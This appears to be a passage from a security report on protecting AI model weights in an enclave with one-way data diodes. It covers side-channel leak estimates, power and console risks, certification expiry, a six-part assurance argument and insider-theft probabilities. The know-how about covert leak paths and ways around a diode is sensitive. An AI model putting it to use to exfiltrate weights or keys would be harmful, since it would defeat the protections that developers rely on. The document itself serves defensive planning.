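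Sentyron's box is less straightforward because it sends light back towards the sending network to bring the connection up, whereas Story and den Besten used a splitter. The evaluator therefore has to show that the returning light carries no trace of activity on the receiving side.

Electrical signals can leak between circuits through shared wiring or electromagnetic fields. To reduce this, Sentyron encloses its electronics in aluminium and uses fibre for the data connections on both sides. Ton says that the evaluators measured how much a signal from the receiving side had weakened by the time it reached the power connections. Such a measurement can put a limit on a leak but can't show that it is zero. The limit follows from a standard formula for a noisy channel:

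C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

Here C is the maximum leak rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal is a million times weaker than the noise and B is one gigahertz, C is about 1,400 bits per second. A terabyte of weights would take about 175 years to leak at that rate, but an encryption key would take less than a fifth of a second.

Timing can carry information only if something on the sending side responds to the receiving side. A plain diode gives the sender nothing to respond to, but acknowledgements or a shared storage system would. The best protection is to run the sender on a fixed schedule and have the two sides share nothing. An evaluator can run the sender with the receiver idle, then overloaded, then switched off, and check that the sender's output and timing don't change. The OPSWAT gateway's connectors, which the evaluation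 left out, can report lost data and resend data. A developer who uses them has to make sure that reports from the receiving side never cause data to be resent.

Shared power is a risk for Sentyron's box because switching the box off would also switch off the light it sends back. van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh therefore require a power supply that nobody can control from the receiving network. The Arbit module takes its power through the connector that joins it to the receiving computer, which may be hostile in an enclave. The module has no light source to switch, but the maker's claim still depends on a supply within 5% of 3.3 volts. The developer should find out what would keep the voltage in that range if an attacker controlled the computer.

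Management equipment can also join the two sides. The Arbit and Sentyron products have no settings, so nobody needs a console to configure them. Changing the OPSWAT gateway's settings requires a password and a USB security key. Each side should have its own console and USB keys.

Computers also give off heat, sound and radio waves. The room provides most of the protection here, through shielding and distance, and an evaluator has to measure these emissions at the nearest place where an outsider could put a receiver.

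For an outward link, the evaluator should focus mostly on equipment that can change what the plant does. An outsider who controls the gateway's console or power can reconfigure or disable the gateway, while a faint radio signal will rarely affect it.

### Other ways out of the enclave

Even if someone could prove that a diode satisfies the equation exactly, the proof would apply only to the diode. The OPSWAT and Sentyron documents assume that the two networks have no other connection between them, and the evaluators don't visit each customer to check. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems doesn't need this assumption, because it claims only that data from the receiving side can't leave through the module's own input. That claim would remain true even if a second cable carried all the weights out of the network.

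Sentyron's customers may install several of its boxes only if they all point the same way, because two pointing in opposite directions would form a two-way connection.

Ton warns that Sentyron's box is "critically dependent" on its surroundings and how it reaches the customer. Similarly, BSI limits its result to modules that customers install and run under the stated conditions.

### A worked argument for a weight enclave

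Suppose an enclave holds model weights and encryption keys, and its only intended network connection is a strict inward link. The developer wants to justify this claim:

*Nobody outside can obtain the weights, or a key to an encrypted copy, even if an attacker controls every computer on both sides of the link.*

The claim depends on six others:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
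|---|---|---|
| The diode can't carry data out. | It has no light source at the enclave end, evaluators tested it against leaks, and the developer has measured the actual unit. | A signal is too faint for the instruments but strong enough to leak a key. |
| The installed device is genuine and points inward. | Two people received it by hand and checked its seals. Test data pass inwards, and a detector outside finds nothing coming back. | Somebody replaces it after the test. |
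| The equipment around the diode provides no way back. | The two sides have separate power, consoles and storage, and the sender behaves the same when the receiver is off. | A later repair connects the two sides. |
| No other cable or radio link leaves the enclave. | Inspectors have traced everything that crosses the enclave's walls and searched for wireless equipment and radio signals. | The inspectors miss something. |
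| Nobody carries the weights or keys out. | Guards search people, two people supervise all access, and staff account for every drive until they destroy it. | Staff work together, or a guard helps them. |
| Nothing important has changed since the checks. | Inspectors return after every change and at least once a year. | Somebody makes a change without recording it. |

All six have to be true. If the developer is 99% confident in each, and the six are independent, its confidence that all of them are true is 0.99⁶, or about 94%.

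The evidence about the diode is the strongest because the device is small, simple and easy to test. That evidence can still go out of date as attackers' methods improve, so BSI suggests regular reassessment, perhaps every year, for users who need current results. BSI's certificate for the Arbit module expires in February 2031. *Sphyrna Security Unidirectional Gateway*, an entry in the sec-certs catalogue of certificates, lists that product's certificate as valid only until 7 September 2026. Anyone relying on it now should check whether the maker has renewed it.

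The claim about cables is harder to support in a large cluster. If the cluster has 10,000 cables, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being a way out that the inspectors miss, the chance of at least one missed way out is almost 10%. The developer can reduce this chance by putting the whole enclave in a closed room and checking what crosses the walls. If only a dozen cables and pipes do, the chance falls to about 0.01% at the same error rate. Radio links need a separate check.

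The argument covers theft but not sabotage. To protect integrity as well, the developer would have to show that nothing harmful can enter through the link, and the weakest evidence for that would be the performance of the content filters. If the enclave also has a capped outward path for answers, the top claim must be weakened to a limit on how much data leaves in a given time, and it can no longer cover the keys.

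The weakest step in the argument that the weights are safe from theft is the claim that nobody carries them or the keys out. No test can show that an employee is honest in the way a detector can show that a fibre is dark. The other claims depend on the same people, since someone with access to the room could also replace the diode, connect a cable or hide a change from the inspectors, and a certificate doesn't help with this. Fernández Otero assumes that staff with physical access won't do anything malicious, whereas the SL5 draft and Daughety and colleagues count insiders among the attackers.

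Nevo's example of fifty employees, each with a 2% chance of being willing to steal the weights, illustrates how the developer can reduce the risk of insider theft. If a rule that two people must always be present means a theft needs two willing employees instead of one, the chance that the staff include enough of them falls from about 64% to about 26%. Keeping the rule and cutting the number of people with access from fifty to ten lowers the chance to about 1.6%. For this enclave, removing those forty people's access would probably do more to prevent theft than buying a better diode.
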